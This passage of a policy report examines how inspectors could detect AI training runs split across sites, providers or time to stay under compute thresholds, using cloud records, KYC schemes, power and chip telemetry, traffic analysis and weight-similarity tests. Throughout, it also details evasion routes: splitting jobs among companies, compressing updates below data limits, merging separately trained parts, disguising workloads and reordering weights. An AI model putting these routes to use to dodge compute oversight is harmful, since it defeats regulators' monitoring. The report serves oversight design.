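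Honest developers will accept some loss of efficiency as well. A developer facing a wait of more than four years for a grid connection can easily justify using 5% or even 20% more compute, and an inspector still has to add its jobs together. Inefficiency is a reasonable argument against expecting many hidden runs spread over thousands of small clusters, but an inspector cannot rely on it for two or three large sites or for jobs run in sequence.

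## Linking jobs through cloud, customer and chip records

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which record who rented what, and for how long, so they can bill them. An inspector trying to connect jobs at two or three large sites can start with these records. They show fairly reliably that one customer ran several large jobs, but seldom whether those jobs trained the same model.

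### What a cloud company knows about a job

Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies and interviewed several of them about the technical data they collect. The table shows their findings and what each kind of record could contribute to attribution.

| Record | Do companies collect it? | Can the customer falsify it? | Use in linking jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
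| Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses, times of access | yes | much of it | which jobs have the same customer |
| Hardware rented and hours of use | yes | hardly, if at all | dates and maximum compute of each job |
| Power use and traffic between machines | yes | partly, probably at a cost in performance | whether a job looks like training |
| Data entering and leaving the cluster | yes, and some bill for it | partly | possible transfers of checkpoints or updates |
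| How busy each chip and its memory are | some do | partly, probably at a cost in performance | a closer estimate of compute |
| Code, training data, settings, weights | no | not applicable | direct evidence of what the job trained |

Billing records are the most trustworthy, but they give an upper limit on compute rather than the amount used. In the example run, a job on 7,000 H100s for 33 days could have performed at most 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold. At 40% of peak speed it performed 0.8 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. To estimate the actual figure, the cloud company has to measure or assume how busy the chips were.

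The records leave out code, data and weights by design. Cloud companies promise not to look at a customer's data unless they must to keep the cluster running or comply with the law. Some also offer confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps the company from reading data even while the chips are processing them. A cloud company may therefore know that a 2.8-terabyte file left a cluster on a certain day, but not that the file was a checkpoint.

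### One company's sites and several companies' sites

Heim and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to detect a training run spread over several data centres if one company owns them all. Suppose the example run's three sequential jobs are at three such sites. All three jobs appear under one customer, and the traffic meters show 2.8 terabytes leaving one site and arriving at the next between jobs. If the developer keeps the checkpoint in the company's storage service, the company could presumably also see that the second job began by reading a file that the first had written.

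If the jobs run at three different companies, each company has a record of one job below the threshold, under a different account number. One company knows that a large file left and another that a large file arrived, but neither has a reason to tell the other.

Heim and colleagues expected that few developers could take advantage of this. Only a limited number of companies can supply enough chips, and a new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last. In 2024, they judged a threshold of 10^26 operations to be slightly above the compute used for existing models. With a threshold at that level, a developer would have to split the next model's training among more than ten companies to keep every piece below it. This argument is much weaker for the European threshold, since three companies are enough for the example run.

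### Adding up one customer's jobs

Seferis and Fist propose a method for finding split runs in records like these. It depends on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies are able to train a leading model.
- Those companies can record each job's hardware, duration, computing rate and traffic without seeing the customer's code or data.
- They can establish who each customer is.
- They can report large jobs, and the customers behind them, to each other or to a central regulator.
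- The developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that such reporting is only partly in place and that the main obstacle is political, because several countries would have to cooperate.

The method first classifies each job. If the customer declares that a job is training, the algorithm classifies it as training. Otherwise, it compares three quantities with set thresholds: the job's total compute, its computing rate (total compute divided by duration) and the speed of the connections between its machines. It classifies the job as training if all three reach their thresholds, as "potentially training" if one or two do, and as something else if none do.

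The limit on total compute has to be well below the legal threshold at this stage, because small jobs may add up to a large run. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24. The same ratio gives 10^23 for the European threshold of 10^25, which 29 H100s can perform in 100 days at 40% of peak speed. They would set the limit on computing rate low enough that a developer staying below it would need three to four years to train a leading model. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a three-year minimum implies a limit of about 10^17 FLOP per second, or roughly 260 H100s at 40% of peak speed.

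Seferis and Fist argue that a developer cannot defeat the classification by disguising a job, because the developer can add fake activity but cannot remove the compute that training requires. The argument is convincing for total compute, which the cloud company can check against its own bills. It is less convincing for connection speed, because methods such as DiLoCo reduce the communication that training needs. But a job stays under consideration if it reaches any one of the three limits.

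A second algorithm then adds up the jobs of each customer:

1. It collects all the customer's jobs that may be training.
2. Within every possible period, it adds up the compute of jobs that follow one another. If the total reaches the legal threshold, or if the combined computing rate reaches its limit, the algorithm marks the customer for inspection.
3. It applies the same two tests to jobs that run at the same time, but only if they exchange more than a set amount of data.
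4. It repeats the tests for combinations of sequential and parallel jobs.

To set the limit on exchanged data, Seferis and Fist multiply the model's size by the expected number of updates, then reduce the result by a few orders of magnitude to be safe. For the example run, 0.4 terabytes times 1.25 million updates is 500 petabytes. Dividing that by 1,000 gives a limit of 500 terabytes, and dividing it by 10,000 gives 50 terabytes.

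### The example run and an honest laboratory

Each of the example run's three sequential jobs uses 80 times the first limit on total compute and runs on thousands of closely connected chips, so the algorithm classifies it as training. The first two jobs together use 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold, so the algorithm marks the customer for inspection. The algorithm also counts jobs that a customer has submitted but not yet started, so the warning could come before the second job begins. However, the input that Seferis and Fist specify includes only running and future jobs. A cloud company would also have to keep finished jobs on the list. Otherwise, a developer that submitted each job after the previous one ended would never be counted as reaching the threshold.

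The algorithm would also mark an honest laboratory that trained three unrelated models, one after another, on the same chips and with 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP each. The inputs would be the same as before, and the algorithm doesn't test whether one job passed its weights to the next. It also has no time limit, so a laboratory that trained one such model a year would reach the threshold with its second.

If the laboratory instead trains the three models at the same time, the algorithm doesn't add their compute together, because the jobs exchange no data. The table shows how the total-compute test treats several arrangements, each with three jobs of 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP for one customer.

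| Arrangement | One model? | Marked on total compute? |
|---|---|---|
| One model, trained in sequence | yes | yes |
| Three unrelated models, trained in sequence | no | yes |
| Three unrelated models, trained at the same time | no | no |
| Three replicas, exchanging updates every 100 steps | yes | yes |
| The same, with hundredfold compression | yes | depends on the data limit |
| Three models trained at the same time, then merged | yes | no |

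With compression, each replica's site sends about 67 terabytes. A data limit of 500 terabytes would miss this run. A limit of 50 terabytes would catch it, but would also link two unrelated jobs if the customer backed up a checkpoint from one site to the other every day, because those backups total 280 terabytes. Synchronising every 100 steps and compressing each update a hundredfold reduces traffic ten-thousandfold, which is more than the thousandfold reduction that Seferis and Fist expected would still leave an easily detectable amount.

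They concede that the method fails when a developer merges separately trained parts into one model. If parallel jobs can train with little or no exchange of data, the method has no basis for adding them up. For example, a developer could train the parts of a mixture-of-experts model separately and combine them at the end. Detection would be even harder if the separate jobs could also be small. They recommend that governments closely follow research on decentralised training, and suggest that detecting it might require chips that can certify their own computations.

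The limit on computing rate exists because a single cloud company may see only one piece of a run. One job of the example run performs about 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP per second and would pass the European threshold if it continued at that rate for another nine days. The company can notice this without knowing about the other jobs. But the algorithm marks any customer who meets either of its two tests. Read literally, it would mark the customer in every row of the table on rate alone, including the laboratory that trains three unrelated models at the same time. With the European threshold, it would mark almost anyone who keeps about 260 H100s busy. The rate limit therefore catches the split runs, but mainly because it marks large customers in general.

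### Why outside traffic has become weaker evidence

Seferis and Fist also argue that a cloud company can regard any training job that exchanges data with the outside world as suspicious, because training jobs normally have no need to do so. They add that replicas would exchange updates at regular intervals, which would make the pattern easy to recognise.

This was more reasonable before companies such as Google and Microsoft began to link data centres for training. Some policy researchers want Europe to do the same. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, discusses how distributed training could help develop leading models in Europe. It recommends that the EU clarify how its data protection and sovereignty rules apply to training traffic between member states. If governments encourage developers to combine clusters in different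 countries, traffic between those clusters will be very weak evidence of anyone's intentions.

Network traffic can still help with attribution. Heavy traffic between two training jobs is a reason to ask whether they are training the same model, even if they turn out to be parts of an ordinary distributed run that the developer has already declared.

### How many false alarms are acceptable?

Seferis and Fist prefer false alarms to missed training runs. They reason that only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, so a regulator would have to carry out only a few unnecessary inspections.

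That answer works well for a threshold near the largest existing runs, but less well for the European threshold, where the limit on computing rate alone could cover any customer with a few hundred busy chips. Customers also use much of their compute on work that never reaches a final model. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) notes that development can take two to four times the compute of the training run. A laboratory that trains a single model with 0.4 × 10^25 FLOP might therefore use 0.8 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in total, which could exceed the threshold even though the model is well below it.

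A false alarm does little harm if it only leads someone to question the customer, but it can do a lot if it leads to a report to a regulator or an interruption of the job. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate in classifying jobs might be too high for automatic reports.

An honest laboratory that trained three models should be able to show this easily, since it has three sets of weights and training logs. The customer declarations that Heim and colleagues suggest would not help much here. Three jobs of the same size could be training either one large model or three smaller ones, and the cloud company cannot see the weights, which would show which it was.

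### Recognising the same customer at different companies

When a developer uses several cloud companies, someone has to recognise that they share a customer before adding up its jobs. Egan and Heim propose a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme like the one banks use. If a customer used more than a set amount of compute, the cloud company would have to verify its legal name, registration, directors and tax number. The company would also identify the people who ultimately control the customer or own at least a quarter of it, and ask about the purpose of the work.

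Egan and Heim expect the extra work to be modest. Few customers buy compute on this scale, and those who do normally negotiate with a sales team rather than order online. If a customer's needs are not clear in advance, the company could issue warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. Egan and Heim expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, so the warnings would rarely go to customers who stay below it. A developer that deliberately splits a run would be an exception. Under the European threshold, each job in the example run would reach exactly the 80% warning level.

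If each company keeps verified names in a separate database, the companies would also need a shared identifier, such as a tax number, and a way to connect subsidiaries to their parent. A developer might also conceal its ownership by using shell companies, which exist mainly on paper. Egan and Heim suggest that government investigators make their own spot checks, which should be practical while there are few large customers.

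Even a perfect customer identifier would sometimes link unrelated jobs or miss related ones. A company that rents chips and sublets them may appear as one very large customer even though its clients are training unrelated models. The three American national laboratories trained one model together but are separate organisations, so a search for a common customer would not have connected their jobs.

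Banking also offers a warning about enforcement. Egan and Heim recount that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reports then rose sharply, but customers' efforts to avoid being reported also increased.

### Sharing records without exposing customers

A list of a rival's largest customers would be commercially valuable to a cloud company. One technique that Egan and Heim recommend, private set intersection, lets two companies find out which customers are on both their lists without revealing the rest. If the developer in the example rents from both companies, each learns that they share this customer. The companies or a regulator must then add up the compute the developer rents from each.

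Sending the records to a central regulator would avoid some of this exchange between competitors. Seferis and Fist would replace customers' legal names with codes in these reports. But each customer would need the same code at every company, or the regulator could not tell when reports from different companies concern the same developer.

American competition law may restrict companies from sharing compute records directly with each other. In 2014, however, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission stated that companies could properly share information about cybersecurity threats and that a well-designed scheme was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Egan and Heim ask for similar guidance for compute records, or for legal protection if guidance isn't enough.

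The US Constitution may set a firmer limit. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, but not by a private company acting for its own purposes. Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (2025) examines when a cloud company that watches its customers would count as an agent of the government, and compares the question with cases about images of child sexual abuse. In *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court held that Google had not acted for the government when it scanned customers' files, because the law required Google only to report images it knew about, not to search for them. A law that ordered cloud companies to look inside training jobs would be harder to defend on this basis.

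Lu concludes that the government can probably require routine figures, such as the processing power used and the length of training. Customers have a stronger claim to privacy in encrypted content. She argues that forcing a company to build tools to decrypt it would probably also violate the First Amendment, because writing code is a form of speech. These are one legal scholar's predictions, and courts have not settled how far the expectation of privacy extends to data in the cloud.

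If Lu is right, American law would make it much easier for an inspector to obtain grounds for suspicion than proof. Customer names and chip hours can show that one developer ran three large jobs in a row. The checkpoint that would show whether the jobs trained one model is content the Constitution may protect, so the inspector would probably need a warrant or the developer's consent to see it.

The United States does not generally require even the simpler kind of reporting. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed that cloud companies report large training runs by foreign customers, along with the customers' names, payment details and internet addresses. The proposal rested partly on an executive order from President Biden that has since been revoked. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in June 2026, still described a lack of appropriate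 oversight of cloud operations that matter to national security.

### When the jobs run in different countries

If the example run's three jobs took place in the United States, Japan and France, each government might receive an accurate report of 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but none would know the run's total.

Governments often object to foreign access to their citizens' and companies' data. Heim and colleagues point out that the EU's highest court has overturned two successive arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States. They suggest that when a customer is based in a country allied with the United States, the cloud company could report to that country's government instead, which could then exchange part of the information with the US government. The developer's home government would then have all three reports and would be the natural one to add them up.

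Egan and Heim propose eventually creating an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to set common standards against money laundering. Banks send their reports to national financial intelligence units, 166 of which exchange information through a separate network, the Egmont Group. Compute oversight would need a similar network, because common standards alone do not bring together one customer's records from different countries.

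Governments may find it harder to agree than they did in banking. Nearly all of them have an interest in stopping the financing of terrorism, but some may see lighter AI rules as a way to attract data centres. Heim and colleagues consider making access to advanced chips conditional on joining the scheme, but warn that this could harm the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its partners lead in making those chips.

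### Developers that own their chips

Many of the largest developers do not need an independent cloud company. Google trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres, and other leading developers have had close financial ties to the companies that supply their compute. Heim and colleagues warn that developer and supplier then have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports, because both profit from rapid progress. The records probably still exist, since a large cluster needs scheduling software to allocate its chips, but no outsider holds a copy.

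Governments could begin with a registry of advanced chips, in which sellers and owners report every sale and transfer. A registry entry shows how much computation the chips could have done, though not what they did. At 40% of peak speed, 7,000 H100s can perform about 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. An inspector can ask the owner to account for this capacity, including experiments, running finished models and idle time. If the owner declares one job of 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP and cannot explain what the chips did during the other eleven months, some jobs may be missing from the total.

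Registering whole clusters would also tell inspectors where to look, but its usefulness would depend heavily on the minimum size for registration. Biden's executive order required owners to report clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. The 7,000 chips in the example would have fallen far below that threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international agreement to halt dangerous AI development, which its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) discusses. Under the agreement, states would register and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A developer would then need almost 440 unregistered clusters to match the 7,000 chips, even if splitting the training between them caused no loss of efficiency. MIRI acknowledges that the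 original proposal did not deal adequately with illegal training spread over many clusters.

Registries record computing capacity, so they can't show whether one checkpoint descends from another. Employees are more likely to know this. An engineer who started the second job knows which checkpoint it loaded, and a run lasting months is hard to operate without several such people. Heim and colleagues recommend whistleblower schemes for developers that own their compute, and Egan and Heim suggest offering financial rewards, as American law does for reports of money laundering. A tip may be mistaken or malicious, so an inspector still needs to confirm it. But if it identifies the jobs, the inspector can make a much more precise request for documents.

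Inspections are the remaining option. An inspector can count a site's chips, then check the count against the registry and the developer's declarations against the scheduling records. Heim and colleagues also recommend unannounced or occasional inspections of cloud companies, because a government that relies on their reports needs some assurance that they are true.

Random inspections are more likely to find part of a training run split across several sites than to find a run at a single site, but they will almost never find all of the split run. If inspectors visit a random tenth of sites each year, they have a 10% chance of visiting a given site, a 27% chance of visiting at least one of three, and a 0.1% chance of visiting all three. An inspector who finds one job therefore needs the authority to follow its records to the others.

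## Linking jobs through power, chip and network measurements

Training draws power and moves data whether or not the developer has declared it, so physical measurements can fill some of the gaps in company records. An inspector might use them to find out whether a site is training a model, or whether two sites are training the same model. Most published work addresses only whether a single site or chip is training.

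### How training appears in a site's power use

During a large training job, thousands of chips compute together at close to full power, then draw less while they exchange gradients. This cycle repeats at every step. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, which made the data centre's power use swing by tens of megawatts. Many chips may also change their power use together when a run starts or saves a checkpoint. Chips running a finished model do not follow a shared cycle, because one batch of requests does not depend on another.

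In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on a site's power supply could detect this rhythm. They had no measurements from a real multi-chip site, so they simulated one. In the simulation, the training cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, and power falls by about 30% while the chips communicate. One main job uses 90% of the computing power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The detector must classify the main job as training or inference.

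The rhythm is not perfectly steady because every step waits for the slowest chip, and one overheating chip or congested link can slow the whole job for seconds or hours. A test for a single fixed frequency detected 98% of training runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it typically varied by 0.4 cycles per second (0.4 Hz).

Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research, a Viterbi tracker, which follows a signal as its frequency changes:

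1. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, it measures the strength of the power swings at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, relative to the median for that frame.
3. It finds the path from frame to frame that stays on the strongest swings without changing frequency too often.
4. It reports training if the path's average score is above a set threshold.

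The score is:

V = (1/n) × [sum of L(k_j, j) − sum of |k_j − k_(j−1)|]

Here n is the number of frames, k_j is the path's position among the 23 frequencies in frame j, and L is the logarithm of the relative signal strength at that position. Moving to a neighbouring frequency subtracts one point from the score, so the path moves only if the stronger signal there adds more than one point. A training rhythm whose frequency drifts still scores well because the path can follow it. Inference power use also fluctuates, but no slowly changing path stays on strong fluctuations for long.

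With a meter that took 20 readings a second, the tracker found every training run when the rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% of runs when it drifted by 1.5 Hz, the most tested. The threshold allowed false alarms in 1% of recordings. In a separate test, two readings a second were enough if each averaged the power over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

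A false-alarm rate of 1% for every five minutes still means about three false alarms a day at a site with no large training job. Kimpson and colleagues combined a whole day's recordings, which lowered the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% for each run. Deliberate disguise makes runs harder to detect, and 13% of runs with the most effective disguise went undetected for a full day. In small-scale training, however, the effective disguises needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same quality. With 93% more compute, the example run would need about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 2.4 × 10^25.

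The example run takes one step every 6.9 seconds, or about 0.14 Hz, which is below the range the tracker searched. An inspector could search lower frequencies by using longer frames, but the 96% figure does not apply to a rhythm that slow.

Other regular loads can also trigger the tracker, including inference batches run at fixed intervals and the chips' own power controllers. A detected rhythm also doesn't show which job produced it or how much compute the job used. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone from Nvidia A100 chips could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity in the worst case.

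### Measurements from the chips

Measurements closer to the chips give more detail. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. It sampled each reading once a second. None of the readings reveals the customer's code, data or weights.

Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, totalling about 117 chip-hours. They trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, on the readings. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and mistook other work for training about 3% of the time. When they trained it on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, it was right at least 99% of the time. Such a classifier could carry out the first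 step of Seferis and Fist's method.

The largest tests used only eight chips in one machine. The readings also pass through software that the operator may control, so they are reliable only if the hardware protects them from tampering. Disguising the jobs lowered accuracy to between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases.

An inspector can measure the current flowing into a chip instead of relying on the chip's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The most recognisable part of training was the optimiser's update of the weights, when the chip briefly draws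 less power. Deliberately disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69% and lowered detection to as little as 48% before they added a check for this dip.

These classifiers need examples of training to learn from. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that instead records only the work an operator has declared, then looks for anything that differs from it. In a test on one H200, the method found all 188 periods of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

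The method needs a complete and honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which an inspector would notice immediately. Other errors in the recordings made the method miss training without raising an alarm. Running a job known to be training can expose some of these errors, but not all.

Putting a probe on every chip would require access to the machines and probably inspectors permanently on site. Even then, the results would show that chips at two sites were training, but not whether they were training one model.

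### Comparing power use at two sites

The closest published test of a link between sites comes from research on electricity grids. Several data centres put more strain on a grid when their power use rises and falls together. *Real-Time Edge-based Detection of Correlated AI Data-Center Load Episodes* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector designed to warn grid operators when this happens.

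A simulation placed three data centres of 200, 225 and 250 MW on a model of the New England grid. Each switched between phases of training, such as heavy computation and saving a checkpoint. When each site changed phase on its own, the average correlation between the sites' power use was 0.04. When a phase change at one site gave the others a 45% chance of copying it, the average correlation was 0.43.

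A small neural network used these correlations to decide which case it was seeing. With 60 seconds of data, it was right 77% of the time, while always choosing the more common answer would have been right 67% of the time. Given one recording of each kind, it would rate the correlated one higher about 84% of the time. Chaudhary and colleagues derived a formula for how this figure, the AUC, improves with longer observation:

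AUC(T) = Φ(c × √T)

Here T is the observation time in seconds, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and c was about 0.14 in their simulation. For ten minutes of observation, the formula gives an AUC above 99.9% if the sites keep behaving as they did in the simulation.

The researchers built the correlation into the simulation and did not test whether training one model at several sites would cause it. Unlike a grid operator, an inspector needs to know why the power swings coincide, not only that they do.

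We know of no published test of whether power, chip and network measurements can link real sites training one model. The signs an inspector could look for must therefore be inferred from how training works.

The strongest match should come from sites that exchange updates at every step. Because every step waits for the slowest site, a failing chip at one should slow the rhythm of power use at all of them. A tracker like the one Kimpson and colleagues used would show how each site's rhythm changes over time, and the inspector could compare the results. Unrelated jobs may have the same average rhythm but are unlikely to speed up and slow down together for days.

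If the sites exchange updates less often, the inspector can look for pauses that coincide. In the example run with plain DiLoCo, the chips at all three sites are idle for about seven minutes after every 11.5 minutes of training, so a meter that took one reading a minute could detect the pauses. Two unrelated jobs might pause together by chance, but if one job's cycle were only six seconds longer than the other's, their pauses would stop overlapping after 70 cycles, or less than a day.

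Start and stop times could add weaker evidence. Large jobs often start on the same day for ordinary reasons, such as a new rental contract, so one matching start date means little. Unplanned stops are more informative. If two unrelated jobs each stop ten times at random in 100 days, the chance that a given stop at one site falls within five minutes of any stop at the other is about one in 1,400. Several such matches would suggest a common cause, but that might be a fault in the electricity grid or maintenance by a cloud company that serves both sites.

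### Traffic within and between sites

Within one computing platform, network records can show which chips are working on the same job. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses network switch records of the time, size, duration and addresses of each data transfer, but not its contents. The program groups chips that send data to each other, on the assumption that they belong to one job. It also joins groups that use exactly the same machines, because the switches do not record traffic inside a machine.

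The program sorted 2,880 chips into 19 jobs using one minute of records, and Jiang and colleagues confirmed the result with the teams that ran the jobs. The program also used gaps in the traffic to work out when each training step began and ended. In a test with 1,024 chips, this timeline was off by less than 0.3%.

This is strong evidence that traffic can identify jobs inside a platform, where chips in unrelated jobs do not need to communicate. Using traffic to link jobs at different sites would be much less reliable, because sites may also exchange training data, backups and ordinary business files.

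Traffic that repeats regularly would be a better sign of joint training than traffic alone. *TopoOpt* (2022) studied hundreds of jobs at Meta and found that each job's traffic pattern stayed the same from one training step to the next. An inspector could look for equally regular traffic between sites and check whether each transfer begins when power use falls at both sites.

The volume might also suggest the model's size, but the same volume can fit models of very different sizes, depending on how the sites encode their updates. Suppose each of three sites sends 533 GB at every pause. If they use a ring exchange, the update is three quarters of that, or 400 GB. This fits a model with 200 billion parameters at 2 bytes per parameter, 800 billion at 4 bits per parameter, or 20 trillion if the sites compress 16-bit updates a hundredfold. *CASSINI* (2023) notes a similar problem within clusters,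 where the size of traffic bursts depends on how the developer divides the model among chips and on the training settings.

Starting with a suspected model is safer. If the developer has declared the model's size and training method, an inspector can calculate the expected traffic and compare it with the network records. A mismatch would justify asking for an explanation, and a close match would support other evidence that the jobs trained the same model.

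Encryption hides the contents of each transfer from anyone without the key, but an observer can still record its volume, timing and route. The observer cannot tell from these whether a 400 GB transfer contains an update, a copy of the weights or a collection of videos. An observer at one site may also see the route only as far as an intermediary, such as Cloudflare in the case of Covenant-72B.

Kryś and colleagues suggest that cloud companies might detect parallel jobs from the amount of data the jobs exchange and the internet addresses involved, though this would be hard unless the companies shared their records.

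### When the signals fade

The table shows which signals an inspector might expect from the example run. These are inferences from the training methods, not from tests across sites.

| Arrangement | Shared power rhythm | Shared pauses | Traffic between the sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | likely | very short and frequent | heavy and regular |
| Exchange every 100 steps | unlikely | up to 125 a day | regular bursts |
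| Exchange every 500 steps | unlikely | up to 25 a day | fewer regular bursts |
| Asynchronous exchange | unlikely | few or none | may be irregular |
| Jobs in sequence | none | none | one checkpoint transfer per hand-off |
| Merging after training | none | none | one file per job |

When sites exchange data rarely, as in INTELLECT-1, an inspector has fewer events to compare, so a chance match is harder to rule out. Asynchronous training and Streaming DiLoCo remove most of the pauses for communication, so failing to find a match is poor evidence that two jobs are separate.

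Each site may still look like a training site under all these methods. Its chips usually work in step even when they seldom exchange data with another site, so the power rhythm within the site remains.

Jobs that run months apart have no simultaneous rhythms or pauses to match. The only physical link between them may be the transfer of a checkpoint, which can travel on a disk rather than over a network. An inspector can also check past power use only if someone recorded it at the time.

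Comparing old recordings would not solve this, because a power rhythm is not a fingerprint of a model. The time for one training step is roughly:

step time = 6 × parameters × tokens per step / computing rate

The example model takes 6.9 seconds per step on 7,000 H100s. If its next job ran on 14,000, each step would take about half as long. A different model with 100 billion parameters would also take 6.9 seconds per step on 7,000 H100s if its developer doubled the number of tokens per step. Step time alone therefore can't establish whether two jobs trained the same model.

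### False matches

Shared storage could make unrelated jobs look connected. Suppose two companies at different sites each train their own model with 200 billion parameters, and both use the same storage company for backups. Every midnight, each job pauses briefly to save a 2.8-terabyte checkpoint and sends it to storage. Power use falls at both sites at the same time, and then both send the same amount of data to the same company.

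The direction of the traffic would help distinguish this case from a shared training run. A backup normally travels only from the training site to storage, while replicas training one model must also receive each other's changes. An inspector could also check what happens when a transfer fails. If one company's backup fails, the other company's job should continue normally. If one site's transfer fails in a synchronised run, the other sites would have to wait for it or leave it out of that exchange. In an asynchronous run, they might not have to do either.

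Comparing more sites would produce more accidental matches. Thirty sites make 435 pairs, so a test that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs would produce about four false links if none of the sites were working together. An inspector would do better to start with a few jobs that customer records already connect, then check whether their power use and traffic match.

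## Linking jobs by comparing model weights

Power and traffic measurements are little help in linking jobs that ran months apart. But an inspector who obtains the weights saved by both jobs can use a statistical test to tell, with near certainty, whether the two models had a common starting point. It is harder to tell whether the jobs produced one model.

### Why a common start leaves a trace

Most of a language model's weights belong to layers of units. Each unit uses its own row of weights to combine its inputs into one number. The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. If a developer swaps two units, together with the weights leading into and out of them, the model gives exactly the same answers.

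Swapping two units in a network can change every number in its weights file without changing what the network does. Suppose a network has one input and two units, and each unit passes on a positive number but turns a negative one into zero. The weights into and out of unit A are both 1, and those into and out of unit B are both −1. An input of 3 passes through unit A and comes out as 3. An input of −3 becomes 3 on the way into unit B and −3 on the way out. The network therefore returns whatever number it receives. Swapping the units changes every 1 in the file to −1 and every −1 to 1, but the network still returns its input.

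Training begins with random weights, so which unit learns what is partly a matter of chance. If two models have different random starts, unit 500 of a layer in one has no particular connection to unit 500 in the other, even if both trained on the same data. A job that continues from a checkpoint begins with every unit as the earlier job left it. Further training changes the weights, but unit 500 normally still resembles its earlier version more than it resembles any other unit. Ten units can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and each feed-forward layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 units, so two unrelated models will practically never match unit by unit by chance.

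### Testing whether two models started independently

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this idea into a formal test. The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to reject, is that the two models began from independent random weights. The main version works as follows:

1. It takes the same layer from both models and measures how similar each unit's row of weights in one is to every row in the other.
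2. It pairs the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. It checks whether paired units stand at the same positions in their layers.
4. It converts the result into a p-value, the probability of so close a match if the null hypothesis is true, and combines the p-values from all the layers.

The statistic in the third step is Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (h × (h² − 1))

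Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position between the two units of a pair. Suppose a layer has five units, and units 1 to 5 of one model pair with units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 of the other. Then r is 0.9. If they pair with units 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2 instead, r is −0.3. With thousands of units, even a small positive r is very unlikely to arise by chance.

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture, comparing all 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs. Related models compared with Llama 2 gave p-values below 10^−307, too small for the computer's standard number format, while four unrelated models gave values between 0.16 and 0.60. Because the gap is so wide, an inspector can require a p-value below one in a billion before declaring a match, so that comparing many sites would almost never produce a false link.

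The test also gave no false positives when comparing two models trained separately with the same recipe. The researchers trained both models, each with 7 billion parameters, on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. At four points in training, the p-values were between 0.64 and 0.82.

### Longer training, pruning and reordering

Long further training did not remove the trace. Llemma, one of the related models, was made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the original amount, and its p-value was still too small to express. In the example run, the second job doubles the amount of training and the third triples it, so comparing the first checkpoint with the final weights would span much more further training than Llemma had. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) offers some reassurance. It reports that a model's random starting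 weights give it preferences for certain tokens, which remain detectable throughout later training, and describes a way to compare an early checkpoint with a late one.

Reordering is a bigger problem for the main test, which relies on related units keeping their positions. *FNF* (2026) notes that reordering and rescaling weights can defeat simple comparisons without changing a model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues developed a more robust version of the test to handle reordering. In many current models, each unit has two separate rows of incoming weights, and any reordering has to move both rows together. The robust test pairs the units of the two models according to how one set of rows responds to sample text, then pairs them again using the other set. If the models are related, the two pairings agree regardless of the units' order.

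This version does not produce exact p-values, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be, and its results for all 69 related pairs were practically zero. It also found the link after the researchers replaced and retrained a single layer of one model, which they tried with each of the 32 layers in turn. This does not show that it would find the link if all the layers were replaced.

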